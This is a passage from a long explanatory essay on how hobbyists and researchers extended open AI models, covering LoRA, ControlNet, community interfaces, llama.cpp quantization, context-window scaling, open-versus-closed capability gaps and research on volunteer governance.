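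Ryu, following the Microsoft paper, left most layers alone and trained only the attention layers, where the model relates parts of the picture to each other and to the words of the prompt. The resulting files were 1 to 6 megabytes. A typical one, according to the AI news site Synced, was 3.29 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the denoising network. At four bytes per number, it holds roughly 820,000 numbers, enough for about 130 pairs of matrices like the one above. Replicate measured eight minutes of training for a LoRA against 20 for DreamBooth. (That is four times the figure in the DreamBooth paper, so timings like these depend a good deal on the set-up.)

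LoRA and DreamBooth can be used together, although people often speak of them as rivals. DreamBooth specifies the captions and training pictures, and LoRA is a way to train and store the change to the model. Ryu's first method did DreamBooth training with LoRA.

### Adding, stacking and merging

Small files are easy to share, but LoRAs have a second advantage that comes from the arithmetic. A LoRA is a quantity to add, and a user can add more than one:

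W′ = W + α₁A₁B₁ᵀ + α₂A₂B₂ᵀ

The first LoRA might hold a character and the second a drawing style, made by two people who don't know each other. The user sets the strength of each separately. The picture may turn out badly, since both LoRAs may change the same weights in conflicting ways, but trying the combination takes a few seconds.

Merging two LoRAs into one file is trickier. Ryu's merging tool added the thin matrices before multiplying them:

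ΔW = (α₁A₁ + α₂A₂)(α₁B₁ + α₂B₂)ᵀ

cloneofsimo describes the setting α₁ = α₂ = 0.5 as the average of the two models. Multiplying out the brackets shows that it isn't quite that. It gives a quarter of each original change, plus a quarter each of A₁B₂ᵀ and A₂B₁ᵀ, combinations that nobody trained. The sample pictures looked good anyway. An exact sum requires keeping both pairs side by side, which makes the file as large as the two originals together.

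In January 2023 Ryu added a third operation, which extracts a LoRA from a fully fine-tuned checkpoint. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the strongest patterns in a matrix, and keeps only those patterns. Owners of multi-gigabyte DreamBooth models could then shrink them without retraining.

A LoRA can also be used with checkpoints other than the one it was trained on. The same ΔW fits any model whose matrices have the same shapes, so people could apply a LoRA trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to somebody's fine-tuned version of it. How well this works depends on how much the two models differ.

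### Who made LoRA easy?

Ryu's to-do list included making the tool "more user friendly for non-programmers", but other people did most of that work. In the update log for 10 December 2022, Ryu thanked a user called jachiam for a script that converted the results into a format for AUTOMATIC1111's interface. On 6 January 2023, an extension that let the interface use LoRAs directly appeared in the *Extensions index*. Its developer, known as kohya-ss, also wrote training scripts that became a common way to make LoRAs.

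Hugging Face worked with Ryu to put LoRA into Diffusers, its software library for running such models, and Ryu announced the integration on 29 January. Training now ran on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a gaming card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's files had a different format from Ryu's, so the integration wasn't seamless.

About a year and a half passed before anyone applied LoRA to Stable Diffusion, which didn't exist for most of that time. Less than two months after the method appeared in Ryu's repository, a company added it to its official library. Ryu took little credit, listing four research papers and adding, "I'm just applying them here."

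Later, Ecosyste.ms' *Low-rank Adaptation for Fast Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* recorded over 7,300 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) for the repository, but no changes for about two years. By then the method no longer depended on the repository, and LoRA remains a standard technique. The files have grown, however. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a more recent guide, gives their size as a few hundred megabytes. Larger base models and higher ranks both increase file size.

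### ControlNet adds a second network

LoRA and DreamBooth teach a model what something looks like, but they don't let a user set its position or pose. A user who wanted a dancer with her left arm raised had to keep rewording the prompt, with no guarantee of getting that pose.

Zhang and Agrawala (2023), of Stanford University, released ControlNet on 10 February 2023. It makes the model follow an input picture, such as a sketch, an outline, a stick figure or a depth map, in which brightness shows distance. They wrote that people could train a ControlNet on a personal device. Anyi Rao joined them for the fuller version, *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023).

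Datasets such as pictures paired with poses are tiny compared with the billions of images used to train Stable Diffusion, and continued training on so few examples can damage the model. ControlNet therefore leaves the original model unchanged and trains a copy of part of it.

Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 25 blocks: 12 that compress the noisy picture into more abstract features, one in the middle, and 12 that expand the features again. ControlNet freezes all 25. It then copies the first 13, trains only the copies, and adds their output to the second half of the original network. For a single block, the calculation is

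y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θz1); Θc); Θz2)

Here x is the block's input and F(x; Θ) is the frozen original's output. c is the control picture converted into a grid of numbers. The copy has its own weights, Θc, and receives x with the control information mixed in. Z is a "zero convolution", a simple layer that multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant, both of which start at zero. One of these layers comes before the copy and one after it.

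Both Z terms are therefore zero at the start of training, so y_c equals the original block's output and the untrained ControlNet has no effect. Ordinary random starting values would add noise to a model that already works.

A layer full of zeros can still learn. Its output is w × x + b, so a small change in w changes the output in proportion to x, which isn't zero. The first training step can therefore move w away from zero. That step changes only the layer after the copy, because the effect of anything earlier is still multiplied by zero. From the second step on, the copy and the layer before it learn as well.

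When Zhang and colleagues replaced the zeros with random starting values, quality fell to about that of a stripped-down version without the copied blocks. During training, the model at first produces good images that don't match the control picture, then abruptly starts to follow it, usually within 10,000 steps and in one run at step 6,133. Half of the training examples had blank prompts, so the network had to learn to recognize the content from the control picture.

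### How much hardware did it take?

ControlNet partly deserves its reputation as something a student could train on a gaming card. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth version on 200,000 images in five days, using one Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti, a high-end gaming card. They compared it with Stability AI's depth model, which was trained on more than 12 million images and used thousands of processor-hours on a cluster. Twelve people studied labelled examples from both models and tried to say which had made each of 200 new images. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

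That is a striking result from a small study of one kind of control. It also doesn't mean that five days on a gaming card replaced all of that computing, since the ControlNet used a base model that Stability AI had paid to train. And most of the models that the team released needed better hardware, as the supplement by Zhang and colleagues shows. Some of the settings were:

| Control picture | Training images | Processor time | Base model |
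|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines (Canny edges) | 3 million | 600 hours, A100 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Depth | 3 million | 500 hours, A100 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Body pose (Openpose) | 200,000 | 300 hours, A100 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Labelled regions (COCO) | 164,000 | 400 hours, RTX 3090 Ti | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Surface angles | 25,000 | 100 hours, A100 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Cartoon line drawings | 1 million | 300 hours, A100 | Waifu Diffusion |

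The A100 times for the whole released set add up to about 2,600 hours, or around $10,000 at the $4 an hour implied by Emad Mostaque's estimate for Stable Diffusion. A university group can afford that, but it would be a lot for most hobbyists to spend on a tool they meant to give away, so the team's pretrained files helped them more than the method did.

The last row of the table shows that researchers also borrowed from the community. The Stanford team built on Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that the community had fine-tuned on anime pictures. They also showed that a finished ControlNet works with other people's checkpoints, such as Comic Diffusion and Protogen, without retraining. Stability AI made its depth model by training the original weights directly, an approach that is hard to transfer to community models and doesn't let users combine several controls. With ControlNet,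 a user can apply a pose and a depth map together by adding the two outputs.

A similar system, T2I-Adapter, appeared within days of ControlNet, so users would probably have had something comparable that spring even if Zhang's team had never published.

### One week in February

*New research*, a discussion thread on the page of AUTOMATIC1111's interface, shows in detail how volunteers responded to ControlNet. Somebody posted the paper and asked for more attention to it. One person ran out of memory trying the code on a six-gigabyte card and suggested that an extension might fix this. Another linked to a notebook for running it on rented machines. Then a user called Mikubill posted a simple extension as a proof of concept, warning that not everything worked.

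By 17 February, a week after the paper, the thread listed two independent extensions that supported ControlNet. The *Extensions index* added Mikubill's on the 18th. AI-SCHOLAR, a site that summarises research papers, called the result a "worldwide phenomenon". Mikubill soon added support for the rival T2I-Adapter to the same extension, so users didn't have to choose between the two methods.

Mikubill could move quickly partly because kohya-ss had already worked out how to attach an extra network to the model while the interface was running, without first writing a new checkpoint. The introduction to *(WIP) WebUI extension for ControlNet* credits kohya-ss's LoRA extension as its inspiration.

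Other people built on Mikubill's work. ControlNet needs a stick figure to copy a pose, and many users had no convenient way to draw one. One volunteer offered a file for the 3D program Blender. Another wrote *Posex*, an extension that lets users drag a jointed figure into position and send it to ControlNet. Posex can also run on its own, but inside AUTOMATIC1111's interface it requires Mikubill's extension. That extension needs the Stanford team's weights, which need Stable Diffusion.

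### The interface that others plugged into

Stable Diffusion web UI is also known as AUTOMATIC1111, after the GitHub account that hosts it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository dates from 22 August 2022, the day Stable Diffusion's weights became public. The program runs on the user's own computer and opens in a web browser, with boxes for the prompt and sliders for settings such as the guidance scale. Ecosyste.ms later recorded about 152,000 stars, which measure attention rather than use, and 28,000 forks. Ryu's influential LoRA repository had about a twentieth as many stars.

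Its extensions are kept in their authors' own repositories. The interface lists them from an index, a text file that gives each one's name, web address, short description and date. An author needs approval to get onto the list, but not to change the extension afterwards, and AUTOMATIC1111 doesn't have to understand how it works. This removes almost all of the communication effort discussed in the previous section, but it also means that users run strangers' code on their own machines.

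From November 2022 through February 2023, the list grew by more than 75 extensions. Many are too minor for a company to bother with. One adds buttons for setting the image's aspect ratio, another autocompletes the tags that anime sites use, several merge models in different ways, and some translate the interface. A few, such as Custom Diffusion and DreamArtist, make research methods available as tabs in the interface. This largely matches the pattern that user-innovation research predicts.

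The web UI's licence lets anyone copy and alter the program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must publish its source code. Some developers used this to build Forge, which Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion Web UI Forge* describes as a platform on top of the web UI that speeds up image generation and makes development easier. It is named after Minecraft Forge, which does a similar job for people who modify that game.

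ComfyUI, another volunteer-made interface, shows users more of the process. *Stable Diffusion*, a page of set-up notes, lists it as "a graph based workflow UI". The steps of image generation appear as boxes, and the user draws lines to connect them. This is harder to learn than a page of sliders, but it lets people build sequences that the interface's author never planned and save them for others to load. The same notes describe a package that offers ComfyUI, AUTOMATIC1111's program and InvokeAI as alternative interfaces. Because the weights are ordinary files, users can reuse them when they switch interfaces.

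### From a hobby library to a conference paper

LoRA's small rank was a compromise, and people soon looked for a better one. *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes LyCORIS, a library of alternatives to plain LoRA that began in the community. The paper appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2024.

Shih-Ying Yeh, of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, publishes code as KohakuBlueleaf. Yeh used that account in January 2023 to contribute an image-blending and colour-adjustment extension to AUTOMATIC1111's list. Yeh's co-authors were at universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea and at Apple, though the one at Apple had done the work as a doctoral student in France. It is hard to say whether this was a hobbyist or an academic project.

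Their first variant, LoCon, extends LoRA from the attention layers to the convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the picture and do much of the work in Stable Diffusion. Another, LoHa, gets a higher rank from the same number of weights. It trains two LoRA-style pairs and multiplies the two products entry by entry:

ΔW = (B₁A₁) ⊙ (B₂A₂)

If both pairs have rank r, the result can have a rank of up to r², while an ordinary LoRA with the same number of weights reaches only 2r. For a 768 by 768 matrix and r = 4, both methods train 12,288 numbers, but the maximum rank is 16 for LoHa and 8 for LoRA. A higher maximum doesn't guarantee better pictures, but Yeh and colleagues expected it to help with large training sets and with subjects unlike anything in the original data. Like LoRA, LoHa and a third variant, LoKr, adapt ideas from other fields. LoHa's came from federated learning,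 in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data, and LoKr's came from a method for language models.

They also took care that people could use the results. Yeh and colleagues complain that few people test new research methods because the methods often don't work with people's existing tools. LyCORIS works with existing training programs, and the popular interfaces can load its files.

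The paper then compares settings systematically, which forums seldom do. Ryu had recommended a learning rate (the size of each training step) about a hundred times higher than DreamBooth users were used to, because it had worked, and had suggested that somebody study the matter statistically. Yeh and colleagues trained models with 26 combinations of method and settings, three times each, and saved three checkpoints from every run, 234 in total. Their 1,706 training images were closer to what hobbyists train on than five photographs of a dog, and covered anime and film characters, toys, scenes and styles.

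Research papers, including the one on textual inversion, commonly caption every training image with a phrase like "a photo of" followed by the new word. Hobbyists had noticed that such uninformative captions can give poor results. Yeh and colleagues sided with the hobbyists. They used a public tagging program to tag each picture, removed the tags that described the subject itself, and used the remaining tags as captions for training.

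## Have hobbyists outpaced the labs?

In spring 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote a memo warning colleagues that open-source developers were overtaking the company in AI. It circulated inside Google in early April, according to Fortune (2023), and leaked to the public on 4 May. The leaked text, published by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, is still the usual reference for the idea that hobbyists outpace laboratories. A "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that keeps competitors away. SemiAnalysis said it disagreed with the memo, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought the document was genuine.

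### What Sernau saw

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could get if they agreed to strict terms. Within about a week, somebody leaked the weights. According to Sernau's timeline, over the next six weeks outsiders ran LLaMA on a phone and fine-tuned it within hours on a single gaming card. One team took an hour to train an add-on that set a record on ScienceQA, a test that mixes text and pictures. Several groups built chatbots, for $100 to $300 each, that they considered close to ChatGPT or Google's Bard. By Sernau's account, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

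Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. The claim of "parity" between Vicuna and Bard relied on GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method Sernau called suspect. Vicuna's makers had also trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, so the model partly imitated a product it was supposed to rival. And few of the chatbots came from hobbyists. University teams made Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala, and the companies Nomic and Cerebras made two other entries on the list. The individuals Sernau names (Artem Andreenko, Eric Wang and Georgi Gerganov) instead got an existing model to run or train on cheap hardware.

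### Would the small improvements add up?

Sernau's main argument was about LoRA, and it went further than saying that LoRA is cheap. A LoRA's low rank limits what it can change, but adding different people's LoRAs together raises the limit:

rank(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₖ) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

Combined, 512 LoRAs of rank 8 could in principle make any change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, because 512 × 8 = 4,096. Sernau concluded that a stream of $100 improvements would eventually make up for a small model's disadvantage in size. A company that trained each new giant model from scratch would throw away the improvements accumulated on the last one.

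The mathematics is right, but I wouldn't expect the conclusion to follow, and it hasn't. Adding ΔW to W doesn't add parameters, so a model with 13 billion parameters still has 13 billion after merging 512 LoRAs. Nothing ensures that changes trained by strangers for different purposes are compatible, either.

 

People also kept changing base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and the fine-tunes and adapters that people uploaded for them. Meta's Llama models were the base for 44% of new uploads in August 2024 but only 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Many existing adapters didn't fit each new base, though datasets, code and know-how were easier to carry over. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models on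 Hugging Face, merged models fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. That figure misses people who combine adapters while running a model, but it gives little sign that everyone's improvements were accumulating in one place.

Sernau's claim about speed was better supported, though "faster" can mean several things. Outsiders might be the first to invent a method, adapt it to a new model, or make it usable for other people. They might also raise the best performance anyone can get. With image models, paid researchers invented most of the methods, while outsiders quickly adapted them and built the interfaces. The pattern was similar with language models, though there is at least one good example of a method that outsiders invented.

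### A language model on a laptop

Meta's code for LLaMA required Nvidia hardware. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running the model on a MacBook. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Gerganov's notes said he had "hacked" it in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

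It did work. The main trick was quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. Weights commonly take up 16 bits each, so the LLaMA model with 7 billion of them needs about 14 gigabytes. Four-bit quantization divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scale, s, for each block, and rounds every weight in it:

w ≈ s × q, where q is one of 16 whole numbers

At four bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and the scaling factors stored with the weights bring the file to about 4. Rounding the weights reduces accuracy somewhat, but much less than one might expect. Simon Willison ran this model on a laptop the night llama.cpp came out. By morning he was running the 13-billion-parameter version, which Meta considered competitive with GPT-3. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a model that capable on his own computer.

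Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, also recorded that on the following Sunday Andreenko had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer popular with hobbyists, at about 10 seconds per token (a word or part of one). The next day Anish Thite got it working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Sernau's memo gives a speed of five tokens per second on the same kind of phone. If the two phone set-ups were comparable, the software had become about 130 times faster within weeks.

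Before that "evening", Gerganov had been writing the underlying library since the previous September and had already used his approach to run Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on ordinary computers. He didn't invent quantization, but he had the right code ready when the weights appeared, and he wanted to use them on a machine that Meta's researchers, who had clusters, had little reason to care about. This is user innovation much as von Hippel describes it. Longpre and colleagues estimate that quantized models' share of downloads among popular models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

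### Stretching the context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can consider at once. LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, which was inconvenient for writing long stories. Outsiders found a way to lengthen it, contributing a method as well as a convenient program.

LLaMA keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers. For the token at position m, it turns pair d through an angle of m × θ_d, where θ_d sets how fast that pair rotates. Beyond position 2,048 the model meets combinations of angles that it never saw in training, and its output deteriorates. In June 2023 a developer who goes by kaiokendev and a research team at Meta independently arrived at the same remedy, which EleutherAI describes as squeezing the longer text into the original window:

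new angle = (m / s) × θ_d, where s = new length / old length

For a context of 8,192 tokens, s is 4, so the token at position 8,000 gets the angles that position 2,000 used to have. The model needs some fine-tuning to adjust, but far less than it would need to learn longer texts from scratch. The change takes one line of code. Meta's team tested the method on models of up to 65 billion parameters, while Kaiokendev's write-up was a set of unfinished notes with a warning to expect mistakes.

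Dividing every position by the same number gives neighbouring tokens nearly the same angles, so the model has trouble telling which comes first. Another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, noticed this soon after Meta's paper came out. In *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, bloc97 proposed changing the rotation speeds unequally. Fast-rotating pairs, which distinguish close neighbours, barely change, and slow ones change the most. This let LLaMA handle more than 8,000 tokens with little loss of quality and no fine-tuning. *YaRN*, a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, refined the approach into a method that needed a tenth as much training text as earlier ones and 2.5 times fewer training steps.

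Outsiders reached the original idea at about the same time as a large company, and one of them improved it almost immediately. It probably helped that this sort of idea takes little computing power to test. Someone with a graphics card and LLaMA's weights could change a line of code, give the model a long document and see whether its output still made sense. Testing an idea about how to train a base model might take thousands of processors.

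### The best performance available

The labs are still ahead on general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. In April, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

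The four-month estimate of the lag is generous to open models. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in just 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them more for the public ones. It adds that closed labs don't always release their strongest models.

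The gap looks similar or slightly wider for finding and exploiting software flaws. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, in June 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in this field at its release, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

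A model can be months behind and still be good enough for most of what people want. SemiAnalysis rejected Sernau's conclusion in 2023 but was more impressed by open models in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in its article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

None of these scores measures hobbyists' work, however. Companies trained all of the open models just mentioned, and most hobbyists couldn't run the largest at home. More usefully for someone with a gaming card, Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards match the best models of a year earlier, or sometimes more recent ones.

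Community tools may still offer the best available version of a particular function. In March 2023 Willison thought that ControlNet had put Stable Diffusion ahead of both DALL·E and its commercial rival Midjourney. That was one enthusiast's impression, and the method came from Stanford, but it is plausible for users who needed a figure in an exact pose, a need that overall benchmark scores barely measure.

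### Who pays for the base model?

Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An A100, the processor used for Stable Diffusion, can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second on paper. If it managed 40% of that in practice, the training would take:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 13 million processor-hours

That is about 86 times as much as Stable Diffusion needed. A single A100 would take roughly 1,500 years. At $4 an hour, the price implied by Mostaque's estimate for Stable Diffusion, it would cost over $50 million. Newer processors do the same work for less, but the figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

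Training a base model is, in Baldwin and von Hippel's terms, a large job that volunteers can't easily divide. A hundred people can each train a LoRA without talking to each other, but the processors training a base model have to exchange results constantly. Enthusiasts can now afford to train small image models, but people also expect more from models than they used to, and video adds to the cost because even a short clip contains dozens of frames.

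The image and video models people now build on therefore tend to come from companies. Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded files for the year to August 2025 includes parts of Flux, from Germany's Black Forest Labs, and of Wan 2.1, a video model from China's Alibaba. It also includes DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which handles both text and images. China's lead is better documented for language models. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new fine-tunes and adapters based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026.

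Sernau's explanation of why a company would spend millions on a model and then give it away has held up better than the prediction about LoRA. Because outsiders were building on Meta's design, Meta could put their improvements straight into its own products, and had in effect acquired "an entire planet's worth of free labor." A company that trails the leaders has an extra reason to publish its weights, since it gives up fewer sales by doing so. That may be part of why so many Chinese companies publish theirs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of other companies trail the leaders and publish nothing.

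The same reasoning can lead a company to stop releasing weights. According to Epoch's data, Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max the same way, though it publishes the weights of many smaller models. Hobbyists can keep the weights they already have, but they have little say over whether companies release more.

### Most uploads interest nobody else

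In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023 and found much less collaboration than Sernau, who described a crowd building on each other's work. Over 70% of the models had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. About 89% of developers had never contributed to the same model as anyone else, though they may have helped each other on Discord or GitHub, which the study didn't cover. Hugging Face also hosts small demonstration apps. Of the 100 models these apps used most, Meta had made eight, Google seven and Stability AI five. Another five came from a user called nitrosocke, who worked for Stability AI.

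If people make adapters for their own use and upload them because it's free, most adapters should have no other users, so these numbers don't mean that hobbyists are failing. The few that catch on can be enormously popular. Longpre and colleagues ranked downloads since 2020, counting only those in a model's first year to screen out automated traffic. Adetailer tied with Google's BERT for first place, with 2.9% each. It is a set of small models that find faces and hands in a picture so that AUTOMATIC1111's interface can redraw them. The account that published it, Bingsu, had 5.3% of all downloads. The account of Lvmin Zhang, ControlNet's lead author, had 4.7%, slightly more than Meta's 4.6%.

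Repackaging is popular for similar reasons. Three groups, including the team behind ComfyUI, mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats, and they accounted for over 22% of downloads of models from the latest year. Their work rarely makes a model more capable, but without it many people wouldn't get the model running. Downloads became less concentrated after Stable Diffusion's release, then more concentrated again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14%.

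### From hobby to payroll

Comparing hobbyists with companies gets harder over time because the companies hire the hobbyists. Gerganov's project grew into a small company, ggml.ai, whose team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. One contributor describes a typical path in *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026). In early 2023 the contributor, a final-year cybersecurity student with no hardware for large models, found that llama.cpp ran well enough on a laptop. The student built a web interface for Alpaca, began contributing to llama.cpp late that year, and took a job at Hugging Face in August 2024 after its chief technology officer got in touch.

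The same account explains why the project needed a company. Model makers now want llama.cpp to support their models on the day of release, so they share details beforehand. Each new model required separate discussions between its maker, ggml.ai and Hugging Face, and everyone had to sign confidentiality agreements before starting work. Volunteers are supposed to avoid this overhead of communication and agreements, but the project's success brought it on, and the project joined Hugging Face partly to reduce it.

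Some innovative whitewater kayakers founded companies too, and manufacturers later took over innovation, partly because moulded plastic was hard to modify at home. The equivalent obstacle in AI would be base models too large for home computers. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of models that a home computer can handle, but many of those are classifiers and other small tools, so the median is weak evidence of how large chatbots and video models are.

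llama.cpp also remains open source under Hugging Face, whereas a kayak company owns its moulds. If Hugging Face neglected the project, users could copy the code and continue developing it. Producers are therefore less likely to take over completely than they were with kayaks, at least for the software.

### Where the claim holds

Sernau's claim holds best for the weeks after someone releases weights that fit on hardware people own. Outsiders have repeatedly been quicker than the original developer to get such a model running on cheap machines and to turn new methods into tools others can use. They sometimes invent methods too, especially ones that can be tested on a single graphics card. They have not overtaken the labs in general capability, and other companies built the open models that come closest. If those companies stopped publishing weights, hobbyists would keep finding new uses for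 the old ones but would probably fall further behind.

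## How do volunteer projects come to have rules, and where do the rules stop?

Anyone who can copy and change a program without permission can also ignore its author's wishes about how to use it. Volunteer groups still make rules, and some have kept them going for decades. Most research on how they do this concerns fisheries, irrigation systems, an operating system and wikis. It explains fairly well how members get each other to behave. Harmful uses of AI are a harder case because they often hurt people outside the group.

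### Fishing grounds and other shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that many people use and anyone can overuse, such as pastures, forests and fishing grounds. Many scholars assumed that users would ruin them unless a government took over or somebody divided them into private property. A laboratory game shows the temptation. Each of eight players has e tokens, puts x of them into a shared resource and keeps the rest in a private account with a fixed return, w:

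payoff = w × (e − x) + (x / X) × F(X)

In a game described in *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, eight players put tokens into a shared resource. A player who adds a token gets a bigger share of the yield but, past a certain point, lowers everyone else's return. The group earns most when the players put in 36 tokens in total. Self-interested players would be expected to put in 64, and real players at first did even worse. Letting them talk to each other reduced overuse and raised their earnings, although nothing bound them to their promises.

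Outside the laboratory, her group at Indiana University screened over 500 case studies to find a few dozen with enough detail. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had none. Ostrom had hoped to find out which rules worked best, but there were too many to compare. The cases contained 27 different rules just for deciding who could use a resource. So she looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight:

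- clear boundaries around the resource and around the group entitled to use it
- rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitoring by users, or by people who answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow for repeat offenders
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users make their own rules
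- several layers of organisation, if the resource is part of a larger system

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked this list against 91 later studies, which contained 77 usable cases. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. The last principle had the statistically weakest link with success. The reviewers also worked at Indiana, but where they disagreed with a study's judgement, they used the study's. Most of the criticism they found was theoretical. On a five-point scale of support, the nine abstract papers averaged 2.3, while the detailed case studies averaged 3.9.

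Copying model weights leaves just as many for everyone else, unlike catching fish. But members of a hobbyist project can still use up its reputation, or the patience of the people who answer questions. A bigger difference is who bears the loss. In the game, all the damage from overuse falls on the eight players, so each of them has a reason to raise the problem. If the tokens also harmed a ninth person outside the room, the players could reach an agreement that suited all of them and ignored her.

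### How Debian limited its leader

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers have developed since 1993. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) studies the project's first 13 years using 48 interviews, 34 election platforms and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages. By the end of that period, the project had over 1,000 members in more than 40 countries.

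At first the founder listened to contributors and had the final say. When he left in 1996, he handed the leadership to a trusted lieutenant without a vote. The new leader began calling himself president and started a series of projects to organise the growing group, but members balked. He proposed an elected board, partly because he found it awkward to be the only person with any authority, and several developers then persuaded him not to stand. He later said that a leader had to go "where people would follow otherwise they would just walk off."

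His successor promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. It created an elected project leader who has no more power than anyone else over what goes into the code. A separate technical committee settles disputes, and it needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer. Any member can propose a resolution to reverse the leader's decisions or remove the leader. In 2006 a group of unhappy developers tried this and lost the vote. O'Mahony and Ferraro take the attempt as a sign that members had accepted the system, because the group used its procedures to pursue their complaint.

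Members said they wanted a hands-off leader, but no candidate ever won on that platform. Candidates devoted 37% of their platforms to organisational matters in 1999 and 73% in 2006. O'Mahony and Ferraro compared the 2003 leadership team with the other developers. The leaders maintained about as many software packages as the others, but far more people used their packages. They had also met an average of 43 developers in person, compared with fewer than 10 for developers overall. The data covered 815 developers but only about eight leaders, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

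The researchers could count these meetings because Debian's members inspect each other's identity documents and then sign each other's cryptographic keys. Since 2000, newcomers have needed at least one such signature to join. *Managing the Boundary of an ‘Open’ Project*, by the same two researchers, explains these checks as protection against people joining to plant malicious code. Debian therefore knows who its members are and can deny them access to the project's code, which they value. This applies only to the people who build Debian, and anyone else can run it without proving their identity.

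Younger projects usually have much less structure. Boehm's *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer driven open source communities* describes a common sequence in which a small group improvises, a medium-sized one relies on consensus, and a large one adopts formal procedures. A tool that becomes popular within weeks may have a large following while its developers are still improvising.

### Do a few people end up in charge?

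In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as a democratic organisation grows, a small group of early leaders takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this on wikis, which should be especially likely to resist the law because appointing another administrator is free. They started with 76,473 public wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects from video games to Seattle. They kept the largest 1%, dropped those with corrupted data, and followed the remaining 683 week by week until April 2010.

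Wikis became more closed as they grew. Other things equal, each 2.7-fold increase in the number of contributors cut the odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week by 19%. Administrators also did more of the editing on policy pages and undid more of the changes made by experienced contributors. These last two effects were small, a fraction of an edit per week on a typical wiki. The undone edits also don't prove that administrators acted out of self-interest, because they may have been right to undo them.

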